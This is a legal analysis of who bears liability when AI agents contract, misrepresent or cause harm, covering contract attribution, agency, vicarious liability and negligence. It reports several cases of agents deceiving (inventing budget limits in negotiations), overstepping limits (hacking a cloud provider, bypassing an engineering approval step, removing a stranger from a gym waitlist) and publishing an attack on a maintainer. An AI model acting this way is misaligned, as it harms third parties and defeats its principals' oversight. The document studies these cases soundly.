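Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, two companies' programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. Most American states have adopted the UETA, though New York has its own law, as JD Supra's *New York Embraces Digital Trade Instruments* notes. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but requires the program's act to be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, explain that deciding to use software for transactions supplies the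 intention contract law requires.

Lawyers disagree about why the order would count as the warehouse's. One view treats the agent as a tool. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that software cannot be an agent at common law, and a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* describes programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view the warehouse placed the order itself, much as if it had sent a fax, and can't object that the software lacked authority. Gervais and Nay instead ask whether the system acted within its authorised scope, as a court would ask about a human buyer. The warehouse would then have a defence, because nobody had authorised any purchases. Kolt suggests reconciling the two views by applying agency law more readily the more autonomous the software is.

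The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), comes closer to the first view in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The test in the accompanying guide is who has the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the pallet covers, all three factors point to the warehouse.

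Under the optional Article 8, the supplier could not rely on the order if the warehouse could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the warehouse did not expect it. The warehouse would probably not meet the second condition, because an order for 200 covers looks normal to a supplier of covers. It would have a stronger case if its agent had ordered 200,000.

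UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability, and the Model Law leaves open any claim the warehouse has against the firm that built the agent. Companies that trade with each other regularly could agree on attribution in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for automated contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not approved these clauses as of the May draft.

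### Apparent authority and keeping the goods

If a court uses agency law, the supplier can win by relying on apparent (or ostensible) authority, without showing that the warehouse authorised the purchase. The supplier's belief in the agent's authority has to come from something the warehouse did. The supplier would have a strong case if the warehouse had let the agent write from its purchasing address and had paid for three earlier orders. It would have a weak one if the agent had written from a new address and only said it could buy things.

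Gervais and Nay think a company that presents an AI system as its representative should not escape liability by saying the system exceeded its authority. Their argument is persuasive for a business that uses a procurement agent. The law firm FKKS considers consumers' position unsettled, and expects it to depend on how the consumer set up the agent and what confirmations the software required. A shopper who connects an assistant to an email account may not realise that strangers will take its messages as binding.

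The warehouse can also bind itself afterwards by ratifying the order. Suppose the covers arrive on Monday and the manager, who has the company's authority to buy supplies, reads the order and the price. If he puts the covers on the pallets, the company has probably ratified the order and owes $6,000. It cannot ratify only the terms it likes, keeping the covers but rejecting the price. If he promptly sends everything back, the company has not ratified the order.

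Ratification requires knowledge of the important facts. If the manager uses the covers because he thinks they are free samples, the company has not ratified the contract, though it may still owe a reasonable sum for what it used. Payment normally looks like acceptance, but it would be weak evidence if the company's accounts software paid the invoice before anyone had noticed the order, because nobody would have known what they were accepting.

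An agent might also obtain a contract by lying. In 100 simulated negotiations reported by Gervais and Nay, AI agents always reached agreement, but they invented budget limits and costs that their instructions did not mention. Under agency law, a principal is generally responsible for misrepresentations that an agent makes within its authority, so a supplier who lowered its price because of an invented budget limit might be able to cancel the deal or claim damages. The experiment needs repeating, since Claude Code designed it, ran it and made the first evaluation with little human direction. But a company that has read about such results will find it harder to argue that its own agent's false claims were unforeseeable.

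### Trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between trading programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. Few orders remained, and the platform began buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best available price to close the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money.

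That price came from B2C2's program, which had a fallback for times when it lacked market data. It offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04:

10 / 0.04 = 250

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

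Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges looked to the programmer. The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so his state of mind was the best guide to what the program's offer meant. The judges asked whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades took place, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept the offer, and whether he wrote the program to exploit such a mistake. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when data ran out, and the judges found no such knowledge or purpose. They also considered the buyers mistaken about how the platform would work rather than about the terms of the trade, and B2C2 won the contract claim.

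Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented and would have let the reversal stand. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test fits language-model agents badly because nobody writes their offers in advance. Suppose a warehouse's agent offers a month's storage for $4 instead of $1,000, and a customer's agent accepts. The engineers who trained the customer's model had never heard of the warehouse, and the customer had only asked for cheap storage. The customer's agent might have queried the price on another run. A court that looks only for a programmer who foresaw the mistake will almost never find one, so it will let absurd bargains stand.

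The test could also exclude the best evidence. The accepting agent's trace might contain a note that the seller has probably misplaced a decimal point and that the agent should accept quickly. Ignoring that note would be strange, even though no programmer knew what it recorded. Mance's approach avoids the problem by judging the price when somebody learns of it.

UNCITRAL's Article 8 is closer to Mance's view, since its test is what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known. A court would still have to decide how much an owner who is asleep should know about a deal that the software has just made. I would include any alert or suspicious entry that the owner's system recorded, because otherwise companies could protect bad bargains by not checking their records.

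### Moffatt and later rulings on chatbots

The tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* avoided most of these questions. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, which contradicted another page of the website. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

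The case is a weaker precedent for AI agents than its fame suggests. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) note in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that it does not bind American courts and arose from a straightforward consumer dispute. The chatbot was on the airline's own website and described the airline's own fares. When an agent contacts strangers through other companies' systems, it is less clear whose statement it is making.

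In September 2025, a Hamburg court went somewhat further and treated a chatbot's false statement as the company's own. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had said on its public account that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim.

A company is not necessarily liable for a statement attributed to it. In *Walters v OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, although ChatGPT had generated a response to a journalist stating that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT's interface warned of errors, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent.

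### Employees, contractors and errands

The closest older rule for wrongs is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful. The rationale is that the employer chose to run the business this way, profits from it, and can usually insure against the risk.

Small departures from the job do not end this liability. If a delivery driver crashes on a detour to buy lunch, the employer normally still pays. The employer does not pay if the driver has abandoned the deliveries to visit a friend in another city, the kind of departure an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". Courts sometimes draw this boundary in the victim's favour. In *Bushey v United States* (1968), a drunken seaman returning to his ship damaged the dry dock by opening its valves. The court held the government liable because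 sailors returning drunk were a foreseeable risk of running a ship.

Cheong and colleagues argue that these tests do not carry over to software. Courts look for personal motives, drunkenness or tiredness, none of which applies to an AI agent. Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the employee, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it owes no legal duties. A court could get around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent, but it would be extending the rule.

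Yao compares a user who sets only the goal to a householder who hires a plumbing firm. The firm is an independent contractor, so the householder is generally not liable for a plumber's carelessness. Gervais and Nay draw the opposite conclusion from the agent's freedom to choose the means. They argue that someone who delegates more discretion takes on more risk, as an employer does when it gives an employee a broader role.

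Gervais and Nay have the better argument where a business runs the agent as part of its own operations. A contractor has a separate business, which the injured person can sue and which can buy insurance. An AI agent has neither money nor insurance, so treating it as a contractor would leave the injured person with no contractor able to pay. Yao puts the developer or deployer in the contractor's place. That makes sense when an ordinary consumer uses a finished product, because the company that supplies the agent resembles the plumbing firm. It makes less sense for the warehouse, which gave its agent control of the compressors and profited from the lower bills.

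### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao's framework classifies the step that caused harm, because one run can contain several kinds of interaction. Joint planning has two forms, depending on whether the person or the AI system directs it.

| Interaction | Example | Closest older rule | Who would answer for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot begins encouraging self-harm without any prompting | An employee's frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |
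| Pure tool use | A person directs a program step by step | Defective products and inadequate warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning, where the person sets the goal | An agent books a flight and chooses how | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer for unsafe methods, and the user for methods the user controlled or approved |
| Joint planning, where the person follows advice | A lawyer files court papers citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional negligence and negligent misrepresentation | The lawyer, or the developer if the interface hid the uncertainty |

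To sort a harmful step, Yao would have a court ask four questions of the records:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's recorded subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible act or one that affects outsiders, without asking?

The second question separates drift from joint planning. The fourth determines whether the agent should have asked for confirmation but does not by itself change the category.

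In February 2026, a coding agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library, after his project rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it few instructions and did not read the post before it appeared.

Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator's handover of the work was joint planning with a lawful goal. The agent drifted when it turned the rejection into an attack, because nothing in its instructions called for one. Publishing the post was joint planning again, since the operator had permitted blogging, but the agent took a step with legal consequences without confirmation. Yao would hold the operator liable according to how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. The developer might bear the main liability if its software let agents publish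 damaging claims without review.

Yao's drift label is open to challenge. If the agent wrote the post to shame Shambaugh into accepting its code, the attack was a means to the operator's goal, though a bad one. A salesman who slanders a competitor to win an order is usually still doing his employer's business, and the employer is liable. On that reading, the operator has a weaker case for escaping liability than the label suggests. The trace would have to show why the agent wrote the post, and an agent's stated reasons are uncertain evidence of that.

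Calling the act a frolic also creates a practical problem. When an employee is on a frolic, the victim can still sue the employee. Yao puts the developer in the employee's place, but OpenClaw, the kind of software reportedly involved, is free and runs on the user's own computer. The operator might be Shambaugh's only realistic defendant.

### Can something be an agent without an agent's duties?

Cheong and colleagues reject the whole analogy between AI agents and legal agents. They argue that AI agents cannot reliably provide any of the loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that legal agents owe their principals. They cite a test in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner made an urgent-sounding request. In another study, most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. *Using Agency Law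 to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly criticises what it calls the "duck test", under which software that looks and acts like an agent becomes one in law.

These failures are good reasons not to trust an AI agent with one's email, but weaker reasons to deny an outsider's claim, because the four duties protect the principal. A pedestrian run over by a delivery driver does not have to prove that the driver was loyal or competent, and the employer cannot escape liability by proving that the driver was disloyal or incompetent. If anything, a company that sends out an agent it knows to be unreliable has less reason to complain about paying.

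Cheong and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. Agency law assumes a principal and an agent, but an AI agent's conduct also depends on the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer that wrote its standing instructions and the suppliers of its tools. The user cannot see or change most of what they did. If "principal" means whoever controls the agent, several companies partly qualify, and perhaps none fully does.

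Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never needed to find a mind before attributing intent. Courts infer a person's intent from conduct, and they attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. They therefore separate an AI system's status from the attribution of its acts. A court can treat an agent's act as intentional for a particular legal purpose and charge it to a company, without making the agent a person. They propose five factors:

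- how much the system did on its own initiative
- how persistently it pursued a goal around obstacles
- whether its design invited people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was and how vulnerable the people in it were.

In the Shambaugh case, the first two factors would support treating the attack as deliberate for a defamation claim, though this would not make the operator guilty of a crime. As Lee and colleagues point out, no court has adopted the factors as a test. The factors also help more with deciding whether an act counts as intentional than with deciding whose act it is. Gervais and Nay only partly answer the objection about several companies. They would divide responsibility according to what developers, deployers, integrators and users each control, but they do not explain how to weigh one kind of control against another.

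Some older rules hold a person liable for another's acts without attributing intent to a mind. *Operational Agency* describes how Roman law dealt with enslaved people, who could trade but had no legal personality. A master who had ordered a transaction was fully liable for it. If the enslaved person was managing a fund that the master had set aside, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. A spending limit on an AI agent looks similar, but it would be unfair to enforce a limit against a counterparty who could not see it.

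Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to dogs, as Farrar (2026) reports, in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* They would sort systems by how dangerous the systems are and whether anyone can answer for them. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and the owner pays for its mistakes. A system that prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. The comparison is useful because nobody has to ask what a dog intended. However, the traditional common law held a dog's owner strictly liable only if the owner knew the dog was dangerous. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the first victim of an unexpected failure would have to prove negligence.

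### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, removes the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of these theories applies.

AB 316's bar matters because negligence law sometimes excuses a defendant when someone else's independent and unforeseeable act intervenes. If a warehouse leaves a door unlocked and an arsonist burns down the building next door, the warehouse may argue that the arsonist broke the chain of causation. Under AB 316, it cannot make that argument about its own AI agent.

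Suppose the salmon had spoiled in California. The warehouse could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided to stop the cooling. But it could argue that no careful company would have expected the agent to use a model meant for frozen goods, and that the system provider was to blame for offering that model. The provider could reply that the warehouse should have tested the agent with chilled fish.

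"The agent acted on its own" is not a defence, but "nobody could have predicted what it would do" may still be one if the evidence supports it. The two arguments are similar, so courts will have to prevent defendants from simply rewording the first as the second. A sensible way would be to define the foreseeable risk broadly. Anyone could have predicted that an agent rewarded for saving electricity might stop the cooling for too long, even though nobody could have predicted that it would do so for six hours on that particular Saturday.

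AB 316 also does not decide whether the warehouse is vicariously liable for its agent. An importer who cannot prove negligence, breach of contract or some other ground still loses, even though the warehouse is barred from blaming the software.

### When the vendor is the agent in law

In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California applied agency law to Workday, a company that supplied hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination, although it was not his prospective employer.

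American employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, the court in Mobley v. Workday allowed part of the case to proceed on that basis. It found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. He alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision and did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In May 2025, it allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

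FKKS describes the ruling as treating Workday's tools as the employer's agent, but the legal agent was Workday itself. Most of Cheong and colleagues' objections do not apply to Workday, because a company can owe duties, hold assets and appear in court. Delegating a decision to a company can therefore add a defendant without releasing the employer. The reasoning would not transfer easily to the salmon case, because the ruling rests on statutes that expressly cover agents. If the warehouse's system provider only sold software, an importer would need some other ground for suing it.

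The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has long had a comparable rule for sales staff. Courts held in the 1950s that a seller is responsible for misrepresentations its salespeople make within their apparent authority, even if the seller tried to prevent them. That rule would fit an AI sales agent that invents a discount well, because the customer is misled in the same way. In September 2024, the FTC's then chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

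The FTC has been more cautious about pursuing the makers of AI tools. In December 2025, under chairman Andrew Ferguson, it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce fake customer reviews. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson had objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because a customer might use it for fraud. On that reasoning, a shop that deploys a sales agent that deceives customers is at greater risk of FTC action than the company that supplied the general-purpose model, unless the supplier also made deceptive claims.

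## Negligence by developers, deployers and users

Unlike vicarious liability, negligence requires the claimant to show that the defendant itself was careless. With an AI agent, any carelessness often happens long before the harm, when somebody trains the model, chooses the tools or switches the agent on.

### Alice's fitness class

IMDA's working group applied negligence law to the case of Alice, whose AI agent hacks a cloud provider at midnight to book a fitness class instead of waking her to ask. Company Y sells the agent to the public as a personal assistant. Alice lets it use a document that she stores with cloud provider Z and that contains her name, phone number and credit card details. With every new task, she reminds the agent to ask her first, and gives purchases as an example of when to ask.

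Z's service is down for maintenance when booking for the class opens, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. Z has industry-standard security, but the break-in prolongs the outage and costs Z money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Criminals use the leaked data to steal some of those customers' identities, and the victims lose money.

To get compensation, Z and the victims have to show that a defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their loss, and that the loss was not too remote.

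### Who owed a duty to strangers?

In Singapore, a duty of care requires foreseeable harm and "proximity", a sufficiently close relationship between claimant and defendant. A court can still refuse to recognise a duty for policy reasons. The group generally agreed that carelessness by anyone involved could foreseeably harm Z and its customers.

Proximity was harder to establish. Company Y has never dealt with the people whose data leaked, and a duty to them could become a duty to the whole world. However, Y wants its agent to be used on a large scale and controls much of how it behaves, which supports a duty. Some members argued that a company with this much control should have potential victims in mind. Alice is closer to Z because she is its customer, but their contract may already settle who pays for damage connected with her account.

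An American court might also reject the claims because the losses are financial. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that American negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely economic loss. The victims could therefore lose before the court considers whether anyone was careless. The salmon importer has a better chance of recovering because its goods were physically damaged.

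Company Y's terms of use warn that the agent may take unexpected actions and make users responsible for what it does. The group thought this disclaimer might limit Y's duty or even prevent one from arising. This argument is stronger against Alice, who accepted the terms, than against strangers who never saw them. The group also worried that if every company in the chain disclaimed responsibility, the user would bear all the risk. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act restricts some disclaimers.

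### What each party could have done

The group first considered what each party controlled, to decide whether anyone had breached a duty. The table lists the main measures the group discussed and a difficulty with each.

| Party | Measures a court might expect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose how reliably it asks for confirmation | It cannot anticipate every use |
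| Tooling provider | Make the browser tool work correctly, and perhaps block websites known to be harmful | The tool correctly carried out the clicks it received |
| System provider (Company Y) | Test whether the agent obeys its user and avoids illegal acts, add safeguards if it does not, and provide approval features | A general warning about unexpected actions tells users little |
| User (Alice) | Tell the agent when to ask, and monitor it | She would have to stay awake to watch it |
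| Cloud provider (Z) | Maintain industry-standard security, and perhaps use CAPTCHA tests to keep agents out | It may not have expected agents to use its service |

Alice has the best defence. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had already repeated a sensible instruction with every task. A court could expect more of a security engineer using the same product. If Z was itself careless, that could reduce its compensation and expose it to claims from the customers whose data leaked.

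The group disagreed about how to divide the work between the companies. Some members would limit the model developer to general risks, such as invented facts and leaked data, and leave particular uses to the companies further down the chain. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the model and should do more. On either view, what the developer discloses affects what the other companies can reasonably assume. For example, if the developer tells Company Y that its model sometimes ignores requests to ask first, Y can no longer reasonably rely on the model to ask.

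Company Y would then need a control outside the model. Software can detect a payment, so Y could make it hold every purchase until Alice approves it. A break-in is harder to detect because Alice had permitted the agent to visit Z's site, and an attack can consist of requests that each look ordinary. A claimant would have to identify a practical control that Y should have used, such as limiting the agent to the site's normal login and download functions.

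The claimant must also prove that this control would probably have prevented the break-in. Even then, Z can recover only for the additional downtime, because its maintenance had already taken the service offline. The identity-theft victims must show that the criminals got their data from this leak and not another.

### What exactly must be foreseeable?

A defendant in negligence is liable only for the types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable when it was careless, but the way the harm came about usually does not have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963 that Singapore's courts follow, workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The boy won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

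Some members of the group thought this would resolve many cases involving agents. They gave the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company could not foresee the theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial losses, for example through bad trades. On this view, the theft is an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm.

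The example also shows that the outcome can depend on how the harm is described. Bad trades usually lose the money of the company or its clients, while theft takes money from strangers. These are the same type of harm only if "financial loss" is a specific enough description. In Alice's case, a claimant would argue that a personal assistant with a credit card can obviously cost people money. Company Y would argue that nobody expects a booking assistant to cause losses by breaking into a cloud provider. The group thought it arguable that the break-in was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation, which would make the loss too remote.

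Other members argued that everybody now knows that agents act unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen and accepted that risk. Taken literally, this would make every possible harm foreseeable, and remoteness would no longer limit liability. The group recognised that foreseeability would remain a problem unless somebody defined the type of harm more narrowly.

Past incidents can supply that narrower definition. One member described a real coding agent that had fixed a bug but needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval requirement. Alice's agent does something similar when it decides that she is asleep. A company that knows about such incidents can foresee that an agent may bypass a restriction when the person who could lift it is unavailable. Alice probably does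 not read incident reports, so the same break-in could be foreseeable for Company Y but not for her.

### The Australian gym

Three months after the group published its paper, an Australian user reported something similar. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, issued a notice about the case on 11 August, relying on an ABC News report from the day before (ASD, 2026). Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* is the fullest of the later accounts.

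A man whom ABC called Andrew used OpenClaw, a free personal assistant, to book his morning gym classes. The agent found a way to book them months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not check whether a user was entitled to cancel someone else's place, so the agent removed the person at the top, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to undo this, it replied that it couldn't.

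The story depends heavily on Andrew's own account. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to do such things, and that nobody had specified exactly which model Andrew used.

If the account is accurate, Andrew's case differs from Alice's in ways that matter for negligence. Andrew asked for a higher place on the waiting list, and Information Age mentions no instruction to get his approval first. Z had good security, but the gym's booking software lacked a basic check, so the software's maker would be an obvious defendant. However, the person who lost a place on the list probably has no claim worth bringing.

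ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to approve and monitor their actions, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks would not have helped Andrew, because booking a gym class looks low-risk. Approval would have helped only if the agent, when asking for it, had told him that moving him up meant removing somebody else.

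The incident could still affect later cases. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places it among a series of disclosures about agents that hacked or deceived during controlled tests. Courts consider what was foreseeable at the time of the carelessness, so a company that released a booking agent in May 2026 has a better excuse than one that released the same agent in December without further safeguards.

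### When everyone has been careful

Everyone in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care and the break-in could still have happened, which was the hardest result for the group. Safeguards for general-purpose agents have limits, and the law does not require a company to eliminate every risk. If nobody was careless, the negligence claims fail, and Z and the identity-theft victims bear their own losses.

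This can also happen with older technology. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian is usually not negligent. Company Y's case differs because it chose to sell an agent that it knew could behave unexpectedly, and it profits from the sales. Some members therefore thought that careful development should not by itself excuse a company, a view that leads towards strict liability. Others worried that companies would have less reason to invest in safety if careful and careless ones were equally liable.

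The group left the question open. It suggested considering how clearly the companies had disclosed the risks, who benefits from the agent, how reasonable it was to rely on the agent, and what insurance exists. Company Y's general warning would be weak disclosure, because it would not have told Alice that her agent might attack the service that stored her documents.

### Care in choosing models

In the cold-store run, the orchestrator chose a warming model that suited frozen goods better than chilled ones. No agent attacked anyone. The importer would have to show that a careful company would have prevented the orchestrator's choice.

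Herbosch argues that deploying an agent clearly unsuitable for its purpose will generally be negligent. He also argues that a doctor could be negligent for using an AI system that is outdated and inferior to other available systems, even if it outperforms human doctors. The same reasoning could apply to a model inside an agent. Choosing an old model would not always be careless, however, since the warming model may have been the best one available for frozen goods.

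Negligence also depends largely on what each party knew. According to Herbosch, a software developer normally has to build a reliable product and explain how to use it reliably. The more a deployer understands about a system's limits, the more care the law should expect from it. If the developer had stated that the warming model was only for frozen goods, more of the blame would fall on the system provider that offered it for any load. The warehouse company would share the blame if somebody there had read the warning too.

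A careful system provider could limit the catalogue of models, test how the models work together, and make the agent stop when it lacks important information. American courts sometimes decide whether a precaution was necessary with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

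B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the orchestrator can use any of 43 models to forecast prices and any of the same 43 to estimate warming, which makes 43² = 1,849 combinations. Testing each combination on 20 loads, at 50 cents a test, would cost $18,490. If testing removed a 1% yearly chance of spoiling a $60,000 consignment, it would prevent an expected loss of $600 a year, which would not justify the cost. But if the provider allowed only five models for each job, testing all 25 combinations would cost $250. A court could reasonably find that a careful provider would have shortened the list and tested the remaining combinations.

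The result depends on the number of customers. If the provider sold the agent to 100 similar warehouses, one round of tests would prevent $60,000 of expected losses a year, and even testing all 1,849 combinations would be worthwhile. The formula is less helpful when nobody knows P, which is common with new agents.

Stopping points would have been a cheaper way to save the salmon. The agent switched off the compressors without looking up which goods were in the room, and a simple rule could have required it to check first. IMDA's list of possible errors includes an orchestrator that continues after a critical failure without alerting anyone, and an agent set up without approval thresholds.

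Of the three precautions, stopping points have the most official support. They fit ASD's advice on human approval, the checkpoints in Singapore's 2026 framework for agents, and the oversight duties that the EU's AI Act will impose for high-risk systems. A court can treat guidance like this as evidence of what careful companies do, but following or ignoring it does not decide a negligence case.

Support for limiting models to suitable uses comes mainly from specialised guidance, such as that for American banks and radiology practices, and the current banking guidance does not cover agentic AI. There is less support for testing whole combinations. IMDA's group lists failure to test an agentic system periodically as a possible error by deployers, and Sarangi and Datta's proposal to assess the whole configured deployment comes from an editorial. The best-known rulings, such as *Moffatt* and *Amazon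 v. Perplexity*, dealt with other questions and give little guidance on how carefully a company must choose its models.

### Radiologists who disagree with AI

An AI system's result can also change how people judge a human's care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, with more than 1,300 participants acting as mock jurors. They were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed or cancer if an AI system had correctly flagged it. Telling them how often the AI made mistakes reduced this effect, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

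The same research team then varied how the radiologist worked. In both versions, AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% of the mock jurors found fault, as Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 53% did. The error was the same, so the 22-point difference came from how the radiologist had reached it. Jurors can sensibly consider this, because negligence concerns conduct as well as results. AJMC (2026) notes that it remains unknown whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

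Two studies tested how people judge doctors who follow or reject an AI system's treatment advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had given either a standard or a non-standard dose, with or against the AI system's advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

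| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among Americans, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. The German results point the same way, but the differences for physicians judging the standard dose and for other adults judging the non-standard dose are small enough to be due to chance. No average rating fell below the midpoint of 4, so participants generally found even doctors who contradicted the AI fairly reasonable.

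These experiments show that AI advice can influence judgments of fault, but they cannot predict verdicts. Participants judged short hypothetical cases without hearing witnesses or deliberating as a real jury would. Singapore has no juries, and German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, which is why Tacconelli and colleagues included physicians. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

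In all of these studies, a human made the final decision, so they provide little evidence about an agent that acts while its user is asleep. They are more relevant to a manager who reviews an agent's plan. If the cold-store agent had warned that the salmon might spoil and the manager had ignored the warning, a jury might judge him more harshly than if there had been no agent. This could encourage staff to follow bad advice to protect themselves. Recording their reasons for disagreeing, along with the system's known error rate, would help them defend a sound decision.

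### Can existing negligence law cope?

Herbosch thinks existing negligence law can largely deal with harm caused by AI. He blames much of the doubt on "technological exceptionalism", the belief that a new technology needs entirely new law. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and he argues that current AI systems do specific jobs with recognisable risks, such as a car crash or a wrong diagnosis. Relying on an imperfect system is therefore much like taking any other risk, and courts can ask whether the decision was reasonable.

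Herbosch cites other scholars (Andrew Selbst, and Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner) who argue that negligence is less suitable for unpredictable AI because the harm it causes is difficult to foresee. Some members of IMDA's group were more worried about proof, because a claimant might have to examine the quality of the training data as well as the code.

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch borrows a solution to the problem of proof from medical malpractice law. When nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved a patient, some courts compensate for the lost chance by multiplying the whole loss by the probability that the carelessness caused it. Suppose an identity-theft victim lost $10,000, and a proper safeguard would have had a 40% chance of stopping Alice's agent. The victim would get nothing under the ordinary rule, which requires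 causation to be more likely than not, but $4,000 under the lost-chance rule. If the chance were 60%, the victim would get the full $10,000 under the ordinary rule but only $6,000 under the lost-chance rule.

American courts apply this doctrine mainly to medical cases, so extending it to AI agents would change the law. Herbosch also concedes that deployers have no general duty of care, and he thinks current law gives developers too little incentive to prevent harm. He wants to adjust existing law, and many of his opponents would agree that the adjustments are necessary.

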